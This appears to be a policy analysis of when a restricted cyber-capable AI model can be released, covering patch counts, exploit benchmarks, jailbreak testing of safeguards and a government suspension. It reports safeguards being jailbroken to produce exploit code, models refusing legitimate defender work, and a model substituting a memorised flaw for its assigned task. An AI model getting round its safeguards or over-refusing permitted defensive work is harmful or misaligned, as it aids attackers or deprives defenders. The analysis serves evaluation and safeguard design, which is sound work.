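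Hashes do not show whether anyone has fixed the flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in September the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws and the ledger only 202. By November the figures were 629 and 217. The ledger may lag because it leaves out details until the disclosure window closes, but outsiders can't confirm this.

An auditor can check a random sample to verify how many flaws have been fixed. Suppose a developer claims that 90 per cent of its 10,000 listed flaws are fixed. The auditor picks 100 entries, checks each description against its hash and runs the original exploit on the current version of the software. If the true figure is only 80 per cent, the chance of finding 90 or more fixed in the sample is below 1 per cent. The auditor sees only 1 per cent of the secret descriptions, and the developer can't prepare because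 it doesn't know which entries the auditor will pick. The auditors that leading developers have agreed to hire by 31 December could do this.

Government records could provide a second check, since a clearinghouse can confirm a total without naming the flaws, but the records may be incomplete. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting flaws to Gold Eagle, so some companies may prefer not to report them. Gold Eagle also leaves traditional disclosure to a separate system, so an auditor who looked only at Gold Eagle would miss the flaws reported there. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* announced that all vulnerability reports to CISA would have to go through a new version of that system after 17 November.

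Samples and clearinghouse records mostly show whether a patch exists. Finding out whether people have installed it requires checking which versions they are running. A browser maker can count these from its own update system, and researchers can scan servers that are open to the internet. The researchers need only the number of the first safe version, not details of the flaw. Scans can't reach a hospital's private network, though, and they rarely reveal which version of wolfSSL a device contains. In these cases, the auditor would have to ask a sample of owners for their records.

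### How to shorten the list without fixing anything

The easiest way to meet this condition without patching the flaws is to lower their severity ratings. In September, Garrity compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. A list of serious flaws would therefore be a little over half as long under the maintainers' ratings. The maintainers may well be right, because they know how people use their software. But if the condition allows new ratings after the list closes, anyone who wants an early release can get flaws removed by arguing for lower ratings. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder to hide, because each hash covers the original ratings, and any revised rating from an outside firm appears beside the original.

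Standards can also change for good reasons. Stenberg reports that curl has been raising its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so maintainers increasingly treat unlikely problems as ordinary bugs. This saves them work, but it would also shorten curl's list without any change to its code. The developer should therefore decide who rates the flaws, and on what scale, before the list closes.

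Merging reports has a similar effect. Mozilla put 316 bugs that its own teams had found in Firefox 150 under three CVE entries. It did so openly and fixed all of them, but a condition based on CVE entries would count only three fixes. Anthropic has also merged many of its findings. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in the ledger in September and more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic said that many of its reports described the same bugs and that it had stopped counting the repeats, so its total of reported flaws fell from October to November. To prevent abuse, a duplicate should stay open until someone fixes the flaw it duplicates.

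A maintainer can also reject a report. The curl maintainers decided that 40 of the 45 reports they received did not describe vulnerabilities, and anyone can read their reasons because curl handles minor reports in public. If a company rejects 40 reports in private, outsiders can't tell whether it was right. Withdrawn entries are also hard to check. VulnCheck counted 419 of them in Anthropic's ledger, and if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the ledger shows only a hash and a date. The auditor's sample should therefore include rejected and withdrawn entries as well as fixed ones.

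A team under pressure to finish may also publish patches that don't work. The incorrect report that curl received included advice to replace correct code with a worse version, which would have created the vulnerability the report warned about. An experienced maintainer noticed, but someone with 300 reports to close by Friday might not, and the list would then show a fix when the change had introduced a vulnerability. An auditor who reruns the exploit will catch a patch that fails to close the original flaw, but may miss a patch that creates a new one.

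A developer that wants an early release can search less. If it scans 100 projects before the list closes instead of 1,000, it will have far fewer flaws to clear, but the software will be no safer. The condition should therefore name the projects the developer must scan, the model it must use and the minimum it must spend on each project. If the condition is an empty queue, a developer that wants to delay release can keep scanning, because each new scan adds to the queue. A closing date for the list prevents this.

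### Flaws that nobody will fix

Some flaws will stay on any list. A small library may have had no maintainer for years, leaving nobody to answer the report. Akrites can patch the latest version of such a library, but a company that still uses a version from 2015 may be unable to upgrade without rewriting its own program. Other flaws are in devices that can't receive updates, such as an old heart monitor or a controller in a water plant. The owners of these devices can only replace them, disconnect them or put other protection in front of them.

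A vendor may also have a reason to delay. If it sells security products and has access to the restricted model, every extra month keeps the model from its competitors. If the release condition requires every listed flaw to be fixed, this vendor could hold up the release by leaving one flaw open and saying that it was still testing the patch.

Even when everyone is trying to patch, the last flaws take much longer to fix than the first. The 25-week estimate assumed that defenders fix 400 flaws every week until none are left. If they instead fixed 4 per cent of the remaining flaws each week, they would still fix 400 in the first week, but they would need 56 weeks to fix 90 per cent of the flaws, 113 weeks to fix 99 per cent, and more than four years to reach the last one.

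With a coverage target, the developer doesn't have to wait for these last flaws. For example, it could promise release when 90 per cent of the systems that had a listed flaw on the closing date have a working fix. The heart monitor and the slow vendor then can't block the release by themselves if they account for less than a tenth of the systems. The target also makes some of the tricks pointless, because merging ten reports into one doesn't change how many machines are vulnerable, and publishing a patch that nobody installs doesn't count. When JPMorganChase joined Akrites, its head of information security, Pat Opet, also said that the bank wanted to judge success by patch deployment rather than publication.

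Systems must be counted fairly towards the target. If hospitals run 3 per cent of the affected machines, defenders could reach 90 per cent without patching any hospital machines. The developer can prevent this by setting a separate target for each critical sector, but defenders are then more likely to miss at least one. A vendor could also improve its figures by declaring old devices unsupported and leaving them out, so the total must stay as it was on the closing date. A device that its owner has disconnected can reasonably count as fixed.

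Installing patches also takes longer than publishing them. Companies take 63 days on average to fix a known flaw on their own systems, so even if a vendor patches everything in the first week, it will wait months to see 90 per cent coverage. If defenders stop installing patches at 85 per cent, the target won't be met, which is also the risk with requiring an empty queue. The developer still needs to set a latest date for reviewing the restriction and decide beforehand what it will do if coverage is below the target on that date.

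## Measuring whether software has become harder to exploit

Defenders can patch every flaw on a list and still leave many others that attackers can exploit. Under an exploitability condition, the developer instead delays full release until attacks on current software fail more often or require more resources. The test should use the restricted model itself, with its safeguards off, as the attacker, because a full release would make that capability available.

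This test measures defensive work that a patch count misses, such as turning on a protection that makes many flaws unexploitable at once. It can also expose patches that don't work. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to trigger old flaws, and some of the agents' inputs also crashed versions that maintainers had already patched. The crashes revealed 17 inadequate patches and 10 previously unknown flaws.

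### Four measures and what they leave out

| Measure | What the tester reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit success at a fixed budget | Share of targets for which the model builds a working exploit within a set time or number of tokens | Exploits that need a slightly larger budget |
| Cost per working exploit | Total spending, including failed attempts, divided by the number of working exploits | The cost of choosing victims, reaching them and avoiding detection |
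| Time from patch to exploit | Hours between a patch's publication and a working exploit for the flaw it fixes | Flaws that have no patch |
| New serious flaws per unit of search | Serious flaws found per thousand dollars or million tokens | Flaws that the searcher can't recognise |

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the largest public test of exploit success, uses 898 real flaws from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. The model gets a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to build an exploit that runs its own code on the target and reads a secret stored there. With two hours per task and standard defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with standard defences on, such as randomising where a program keeps its data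 in memory. Mythos Preview's successes fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's to 21, although none of the flaws had been fixed.

A success rate can also depend on very few flaws. In a test on Firefox 147, Mythos Preview built working exploits in 181 of 250 trials, but Anthropic found that almost all of them used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, the share of trials with a working exploit fell from 72 to 4.4 per cent, according to *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the results. The share in which the model gained at least partial control of the program stayed at about 85 per cent. Whether this part of Firefox became much harder to exploit therefore depends on whether partial control counts as success.

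A tester measuring the cost per exploit has to include failed attempts. GPT-5.5's successful attempts on ExploitGym cost $23 on average. But all 898 attempts cost $34.55 on average and produced 120 working exploits, so each exploit cost about $259. By the same calculation, its predecessor GPT-5.4 cost $423 per exploit on the same software. Token prices also change. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price per token than for the previous versions, which makes each exploit cheaper if the model uses as many tokens as before. A tester can remove this effect by using the prices from the day the defender-only period began.

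The time from patch to exploit has already become very short. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox patches. It built its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. The patch used for the first exploit had been public for 18 days before Mozilla released the Firefox version containing it. From 21 Windows patches, without the source code, the model built eight exploits for about $2,000 each. By comparison, the WannaCry attack in 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. Defenders probably can't do much to make patches harder to read, but they can install them sooner. The share of machines patched by the time an exploit exists would therefore be a more useful measure than the time to exploit.

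A count of new flaws means little unless it is divided by the effort spent finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May. Defenders were also spending far more on searching, so the rise doesn't show that flaws had become easier to find. A low count is ambiguous too. Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability in curl in the spring, which could have meant that few were left, but curl's maintainers confirmed five more from Anthropic's reports in November.

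### Keeping the test attacker the same

A tester who switches to a better model can't tell whether the software has changed. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on current software and hardware. The model gets a goal but no planted flaw and no suggested route. On the same versions of everything, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, as Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports. Suppose that defenders then fixed enough flaws to halve both numbers:

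| Attacker | Before the fixes (measured) | After the fixes (supposed) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86 | 43 |

A tester who used Sol before the fixes and Astra afterwards would report a rise from 34 to 43 broken targets, even though each model could now break only half as many as before. To measure the defenders' work, the tester has to use the same model both times, with the same tools, instructions and budget. The developer must also keep that model available for testing after retiring it for customers.

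The budget matters because a stronger model gains more from extra time. In six-hour runs on ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 found nearly all of its roughly 15 exploits in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still finding new ones well after two hours. AISI keeps its limit at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, although it accepts that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. A tester could avoid choosing between these problems by using two fixed budgets, one that a small criminal group could afford and one closer to a state agency's.

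However, real attackers switch to better models as they get access to them. If criminals had something as good as Sol before the fixes and something as good as Astra afterwards, the rise from 34 to 43 would describe their victims' situation correctly. The tester therefore needs a second figure, for the best model attackers can get at the time of each test. The fixed-attacker figure shows whether defenders have used the period well, and the current-attacker figure shows how much danger people are in. If the current-attacker figure keeps rising while the fixed-attacker figure falls, attackers are improving faster than defenders can fix software, and a longer wait may only keep the model from outside defenders who need it.

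### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

A method called capture-recapture can estimate how many flaws remain in a program after two searches. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose one search finds 60 flaws and another finds 50, with 30 in common. The second search found 30 of the first search's 60, or half. If it also found half of all the flaws in the program, its 50 flaws are half the total, so there are about 100:

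total ≈ (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Together the searches found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different flaws, which leaves about 20 unfound.

The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two similar models break both assumptions because they tend to find and miss the same flaws. If the second search had found 45 of the first search's flaws instead of 30, the formula would give a total of about 67 and only two unfound, even though the program hadn't changed. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither model can find. If a program had 60 of these in addition to 100 findable flaws, the estimate would still be 20 unfound, when the real number is 80.

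The ExploitGym results show how large this error can be. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which come from different companies, exploited 157 and 120 flaws respectively, and 91 of these were the same. Capture-recapture therefore puts the total number of exploitable flaws at 157 × 120 / 91, or about 207. But when Wang and colleagues included the other models and the six-hour runs, at least one model had exploited 239. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that they thought 60 to 70 per cent of the 898 flaws were exploitable, which would be 540 to 630. If they are right, the formula missed well over half of the exploitable flaws, because it estimated only what these two models could exploit in two hours.

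AI tools with different designs share blind spots. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested four tools on known flaws in C and C++ programs and traced 285 of the 307 misses to the same two causes. One was that the tools didn't know about some important functions, such as those that reserve and release memory. A second search is therefore most informative when it uses a different method, such as review by a human expert or automated testing with random inputs.

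False alarms cause the opposite error by making the estimate too high. If ten of the 60 findings and ten of the 50 were false alarms that appeared in only one search, the formula should have given about 67 flaws instead of 100. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) found that almost half of the reports made only by AI models appeared in just one of five identical scans. Snyk sells a competing scanner and used its own results as the reference, so some of those reports may have been real flaws that its scanner missed. Someone still has to confirm each finding before it goes into the formula.

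### Whether flaws run out

Patching alone can meet an exploitability condition only if defenders can remove flaws faster than programmers add new ones. The older evidence is mixed. Rescorla's 2005 study, cited in *The Oracle's Gambit*, found no clear benefit from finding and disclosing flaws. A year later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD and found that reports of flaws in its oldest code declined. The decline was slow, with half of those flaws surviving for at least 2.6 years. Some flaws also remained in the old code, including a 27-year-old one that Mythos Preview found.

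Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private stockpile and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of such a stockpile in a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris used public records for browsers, Android and other software, and put yearly rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent. Capture-recapture uses the same overlap. If outsiders find 5.7 per cent of a hidden stockpile in a year, and the hidden flaws are no harder to find than others, then outsiders have found about 5.7 per cent of all flaws, and patching those would leave about 94 per cent in place.

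These figures describe human searchers with different habits. Rediscovery should be much more common when thousands of people use the same few AI models, so frequent rediscovery wouldn't prove that few flaws remain. It would make patching more useful, though, because a defender using Mythos Preview would find largely the same flaws as an attacker using it. Patching those flaws could protect people from that attacker even if thousands of harder ones stay hidden.

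Even a single AI model needs many attempts to find everything it can. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, a widely used image-processing library, each directing the model to the same 8,115 places in the code. The scans produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. The researchers estimate that further scans would bring the total to about 302, so the ten scans had found about four fifths of what this set-up could find. A vendor that scans its code once and patches everything reported will therefore leave flaws that an attacker could find by running the same scan again.

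More scans wouldn't have found every flaw either. Sixteen flaws in the researchers' check never reached the AI model, eight of them because the tool had no rule for flaws of that type. When repeated scans stop finding anything new, they show the limit of that tool, and the program may still contain many flaws the tool can't find.

### Why benchmarks of old flaws can't show progress

CyberGym and ExploitGym both consist of flaws that somebody has already found and patched. CyberGym has 1,507 of them, disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025. The model gets a description of the flaw and the unpatched code, and has to write an input that crashes the old version but not the patched one. This is easier than finding a flaw unaided, and a crash is well short of an exploit. The best result in the original study was 22 per cent, from GPT-5. By June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 85.6 per cent,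 according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated, partly because about 5 per cent of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw.

ExploitGym still leaves room for improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores from September:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
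| ExploitBench, original flaws in V8 | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

Newer models may do better. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November model is better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities.

Improvements in software security cannot lower any of these scores. Each ExploitGym task contains the program as it was before its patch, so the models would score the same even if everyone installed every patch tomorrow. A developer that promised to end its defender-only period once ExploitGym scores fell below 10 per cent would probably never have to end it.

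Memorisation is a problem here too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an ExploitBench task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different one from 2024. OpenAI suspects that such memories inflated the perfect score. The much lower scores on the summer's flaws support this, although the newer test may also be stricter about partial progress.

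In an exploitability condition, testers can still use old flaws to check whether the test attacker has changed, because the flaws stay the same. Suppose the fixed model scores 17 per cent on ExploitGym in both June and December but breaks half as many current programs in December. The tester can then attribute the drop to the software. If the model's ExploitGym score has also halved, somebody has probably weakened its tools or instructions.

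### Testing the software that people run

Laboratories already test models against current products, but their methods and conclusions differ. OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it no further help. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 assistant agents and the internet, whereas Irregular kept it offline. A claim that hardened software resists a model therefore needs to specify the exact versions, settings and budgets tested.

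To check whether a release condition has been met, an outside tester should choose targets at random from the software and devices that organisations use, giving widely used products a higher chance of selection. The tester would copy each product into a laboratory, in the version its owners run and with the protections they have turned on, and attack it there. Many hospitals run versions that are years old, so testing the latest release would be a poor measure of how easily their systems can be exploited.

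The sample has to be large enough to distinguish progress from luck. If the model breaks 86 of 226 targets in one round and 43 of 226 in the next, the drop is very unlikely to be luck. With only 30 targets, a drop from 11 to 6 could easily be luck. The tester also has to draw a new sample each round. Vendors will patch the flaws the tester reports, so retesting the same products would make software in general look safer than it is.

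Independence is harder to arrange, because the test needs a version of the model that only the developer can supply. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's default safety filters on, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts to build an exploit. The researchers avoided these blocks by using the companies' programmes for trusted researchers. But Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview experiments itself, and only an Anthropic model judged whether each exploit had used the intended flaw. In a check against human experts, that model was right about 56 of 58 exploits and wrongly accepted the other two. This probably made little difference to the figure of 157, but a company whose release date depends on the result shouldn't both run the test and grade it.

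### How to change the result without changing the software

A developer that wants to release its model early could choose to test only well-maintained products. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and Mozilla made hundreds of security fixes to Firefox in April, so a sample of such programs would look very safe. Random selection prevents this only if nobody can remove products from the list beforehand. A vendor's opinion that its flaws are unlikely to be exploited is a poor reason to remove a product. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Xiao and colleagues' study as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview crashed the system with 13 of them.

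The same developer could use a small budget or weak tools. GPT-5.5 solved 13 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks in the original two-hour runs, but OpenAI later reported 26 per cent for the same model. The flaws had not changed, so the difference must have come mostly from how the testers ran the model. A tester can also pick a model that tends to stop early. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only seven tasks, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6, because it often labelled a flaw unexploitable early on. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and counting refusals as failed attacks makes the software look harder to exploit than it is.

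Testing with a weak attacker can also make software look easier to exploit after its worst flaws are fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on Anthropic's Firefox test after Anthropic removed the two flaws that were easiest to exploit. Anthropic suspects that the model had been wasting attempts on those flaws, which it could recognise but not exploit.

A developer that wants to keep its model restricted can do the reverse, by raising the budget each round or turning off defences that most users have on. It can also change which successes count. Mythos Preview read the secret in 226 ExploitGym tasks, but the researchers excluded 69 of them because the model got in through a different flaw from the one described. A release condition should count every break-in, because an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. But a developer that switched to this rule between rounds could raise the count from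 157 to 226 without any change in the software. The developer and the tester should therefore publish the counting rules, the budget and the fixed model's score on old flaws before the first round.

### Software that never improves

Even when a test is run honestly, its result can stop improving, because some products, such as medical devices and industrial controllers, rarely or never get updates. Suppose such products make up 30 per cent of the sample and the model breaks all of them. If defenders reduce its success rate on everything else from 40 to 10 per cent, the overall rate falls from 58 to 37 per cent. A developer that had promised release at 25 per cent would never reach that threshold, because the overall rate would still be 30 per cent even if the model could break none of the maintained software.

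Separate results for maintained and neglected products avoid this problem. The developer can require a large drop for maintained software, where waiting helps, and check whether an attacker can reach the rest at all. If a hospital has moved an old scanner to a network with no internet connection, the tester should attack it from outside that network, as most intruders would have to. The scanner still has all its flaws, but they are much harder to exploit. Owners who can't patch can therefore still help to meet the condition. For products that stay exposed and unpatched, more waiting achieves little unless someone is replacing or disconnecting them.

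Maintained software can also stop improving if new code introduces flaws as fast as defenders fix old ones. Xiao and colleagues argue that faster patching is less durable than producing fewer exploitable flaws. Vendors can do this by rewriting critical parts in languages such as Rust, which rule out many memory errors, or by adding protections that defeat a whole class of exploits. Rewriting a browser engine or an operating system kernel in such a language could take longer than any reasonable defender-only period. A developer should therefore choose a target that patching and existing protections can reach. As with the other conditions, it should also set a review date in case the figure stops falling.

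## Waiting until safeguards against misuse are ready

Some software will stay exploitable however much time defenders get. Under a safeguard condition, which Anthropic chose for Glasswing, the developer releases its model once it can stop people from using the model to attack that software. The condition suits only a hosted model, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the safeguards. Meeting the condition depends mostly on the developer's own work, so the developer doesn't have to wait for rivals, volunteers or water utilities.

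### From "yet to develop" to "robust enough"

In the last week of May, Anthropic expected to bring Mythos-class models to all its customers "in the coming weeks" (9to5Mac, 2026). On 2 June, the company wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for general access. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 and said the model's safeguards were robust enough for a general release.

All three statements may have been true. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch, and they may have finished the work that week. Outsiders couldn't tell whether they had without a stated test for when the safeguards were ready.

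Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic also trains Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests and keeps all traffic for 30 days so it can investigate attacks spread over many requests.

A technique for getting round safeguards is called a jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic published this evidence at the launch:

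| Test | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cyber evaluations | Fable 5 made no progress | Nobody tried to evade the safeguards |
| Single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | Fable 5 complied with none | Attackers can use unpublished techniques and many requests |
| A bug bounty with over 1,000 hours of testing | No universal jailbreak | Longer or more skilled attempts |
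| Outside teams' tests on long tasks | No universal jailbreak | AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test |

A thousand hours without a success gives only limited assurance. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, averaging one every M hours of work. The chance that they find none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000/M), which is 5 per cent when M is about 334. The bounty is therefore good evidence against an average much shorter than 334 hours, but ten people working full time would work that many hours in less than a week. Anthropic later put the total testing before the launch at thousands of hours. If the total was 3,000, also without a success, the equivalent average would be about 1,000 hours, which the same ten people would work in about two and a half weeks. Skill matters as well as hours, since AISI needed only six hours to find a universal technique for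 GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's stated aim is only to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. A developer could turn that aim into a checkable condition by specifying how many hours of skilled work a jailbreak must take.

### A public release without the cyber capability

In June, Anthropic released a model similar to Mythos but without cyber capabilities, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, said that if a college student asked for help finding vulnerabilities in a software package, Fable 5 would refuse and Opus 4.8 would reply. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough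 to complete the high-risk requests passed to it.

Anthropic had written on 2 June that the challenge was to make safeguards both strong (able to stop attackers) and precise (able to leave other users unaffected). Fable 5's safeguards were strong largely because Anthropic gave up precision and blocked most cyber work, regardless of who requested it. This made the model's other abilities available to the public, but the cyber capability remained limited to defenders.

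The later versions follow the same pattern. Liu explains in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that the two models differ only in their safeguards, which are looser for vetted users of Mythos 5.1. In October, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1 and its other public models still blocked most cyber work. In November, it released Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Nearly eight months after Glasswing began, people still need approval to use the strongest cyber capabilities.

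A safeguard condition should list the cyber tasks that the public will be able to do after release. Otherwise, a developer can meet the condition by blocking all cyber tasks.

### Wider access by output and by user

Anthropic's August changes avoided part of this problem by restricting what the model returns. Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security. They choose a code repository, and the product returns a list of flaws, each with a type, a severity rating and a suggested fix. Customers never write to Mythos 5 directly, so they can't ask it for an exploit. If they want help installing a fix, they use whichever models they already have.

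Security companies can build similar products. A tool for a hospital might run Mythos 5 in the background and give staff only patches. Under the programme's current rules, a security firm can also use the model itself and pass on to customers work that its staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let a firm's customers prompt the model.

This is a good way to reach organisations that could never run a model themselves, but it still needs safeguards because a list of flaws in somebody else's code is useful to an attacker. Anthropic describes the product as a scanner for code that customers own, so the protection depends partly on detecting people who scan code they don't own.

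The other route is to vet users. In August the Cyber Verification Program offered approved defenders looser safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and in October it added Mythos. Each approved organisation can give Red Team Access, which includes exploit development, to at most 75 people and Specialized Access to at most 25. Both tiers require background checks and control over the devices that staff use. The entry tier, Defense Access, has lighter rules, but its members will have to use phishing-resistant login methods from 15 December.

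Vetting gives the developer evidence about users that a classifier can't get from their requests alone. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their systems, may ask for the same exploit as a criminal. The tester has the system owner's permission, but the wording of the request can't prove it.

### The June suspension

Three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government rejected Anthropic's judgement of the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model in a way that led it to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received an export-control directive. The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from access and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive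 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed nothing special. In its tests, every other model, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that result is right, the suspension kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had a strong interest in the result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test on models that were still available.

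Security leaders also called on the government to lift the controls, which they argued put defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). Glasswing's partners had lost the model they were using to find flaws in their own code, while attackers could keep using other models.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. The day before, Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos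 5 for other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. But it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, even though the technique, according to Anthropic, had exposed only routine defensive work.

### Government permission as a further condition

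A developer can decide that its safeguards are ready and still be unable to release its model. The government had no published standard for judging Fable 5's safeguards, so neither Anthropic nor its customers could predict when access would return. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-5.6 around the same time.

Anthropic has since promised to give government testers early access to models, and their safeguards, when the models advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. This makes a sudden recall less likely, because officials can raise problems before customers depend on the model. But officials could also use this access to delay each of those releases. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

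Such a process could require the government to name the behaviour that concerns it, show that weaker public models can't do the same, and set a date for retesting. If officials have good reasons to keep a jailbreak secret, they could still show it to the developer and to an independent tester, who could confirm publicly that the problem exists without describing it.

In June, Anthropic could withdraw its hosted release only from everyone at once. The identity checks in its verification programme may allow a narrower recall in future, at least for individual members. This is harder to do for an organisation's account, because its staff may hold many nationalities.

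### What over-blocking costs defenders

Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. SC Media reported this and similar complaints after the launch. Many of these refusals were deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

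Refusals harm defenders more during an attack. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion into its systems, hosted models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, so it had to use GLM-5.2 instead. Such commands look the same whether a user wants to understand them or repeat them. An intruder using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed doesn't face these refusals.

Vetted access can help in such a case if the defender already has it. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is quick for an identity check but slow for a company with an intruder in its network. Anthropic also warns that the model may refuse some permitted work even for approved users. A hospital or utility should therefore apply before it needs the model, and test the model on records of an old attack to find out what it refuses.

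Commey recommends measuring separately how much misuse the safeguards deter and how much legitimate work they obstruct. A made-up example shows why. Suppose that a model's defensive uses are worth 100 units a year without safeguards. The net benefit is the defensive value that remains minus the harm from misuse that gets through:

| Safeguards | Misuse stopped | Defensive value lost | Net benefit if misuse would do 80 units of harm | Net benefit if it would do 800 |
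|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20 | −700 |
| Moderate | 90% | 10% | 82 | 10 |
| Strict | 99% | 50% | 49 | 42 |

If misuse would do 80 units of harm, the moderate safeguards are much better, even though they let through ten times as much misuse as the strict ones. If it would do 800, the strict ones are better. A developer that publishes only how much misuse it has stopped will make the strict safeguards look better in both cases.

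### How to check that safeguards work

A tester needs to know both the missed-misuse rate (the share of harmful attempts that succeed) and the wrongful-refusal rate (the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards block). Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but this figure is neither rate. If 4 per cent of sessions involved security work and the classifiers blocked all of them and no others, the reported figure would be 4 per cent, even though nobody could do any security work.

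An independent tester could measure wrongful refusals by collecting real requests from hospital security teams, open-source maintainers and incident responders, and submitting them from ordinary accounts. The tester should report results separately for each kind of work, because a low average refusal rate could hide the fact that a model reviews code without trouble but refuses to analyse an intrusion.

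Over-blocking can fall after a release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update led Fable 5 to pass about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. A similar improvement in cybersecurity would help many defenders. But a developer can also cut refusals by loosening its classifiers, so after each update a tester has to measure again how much misuse they miss.

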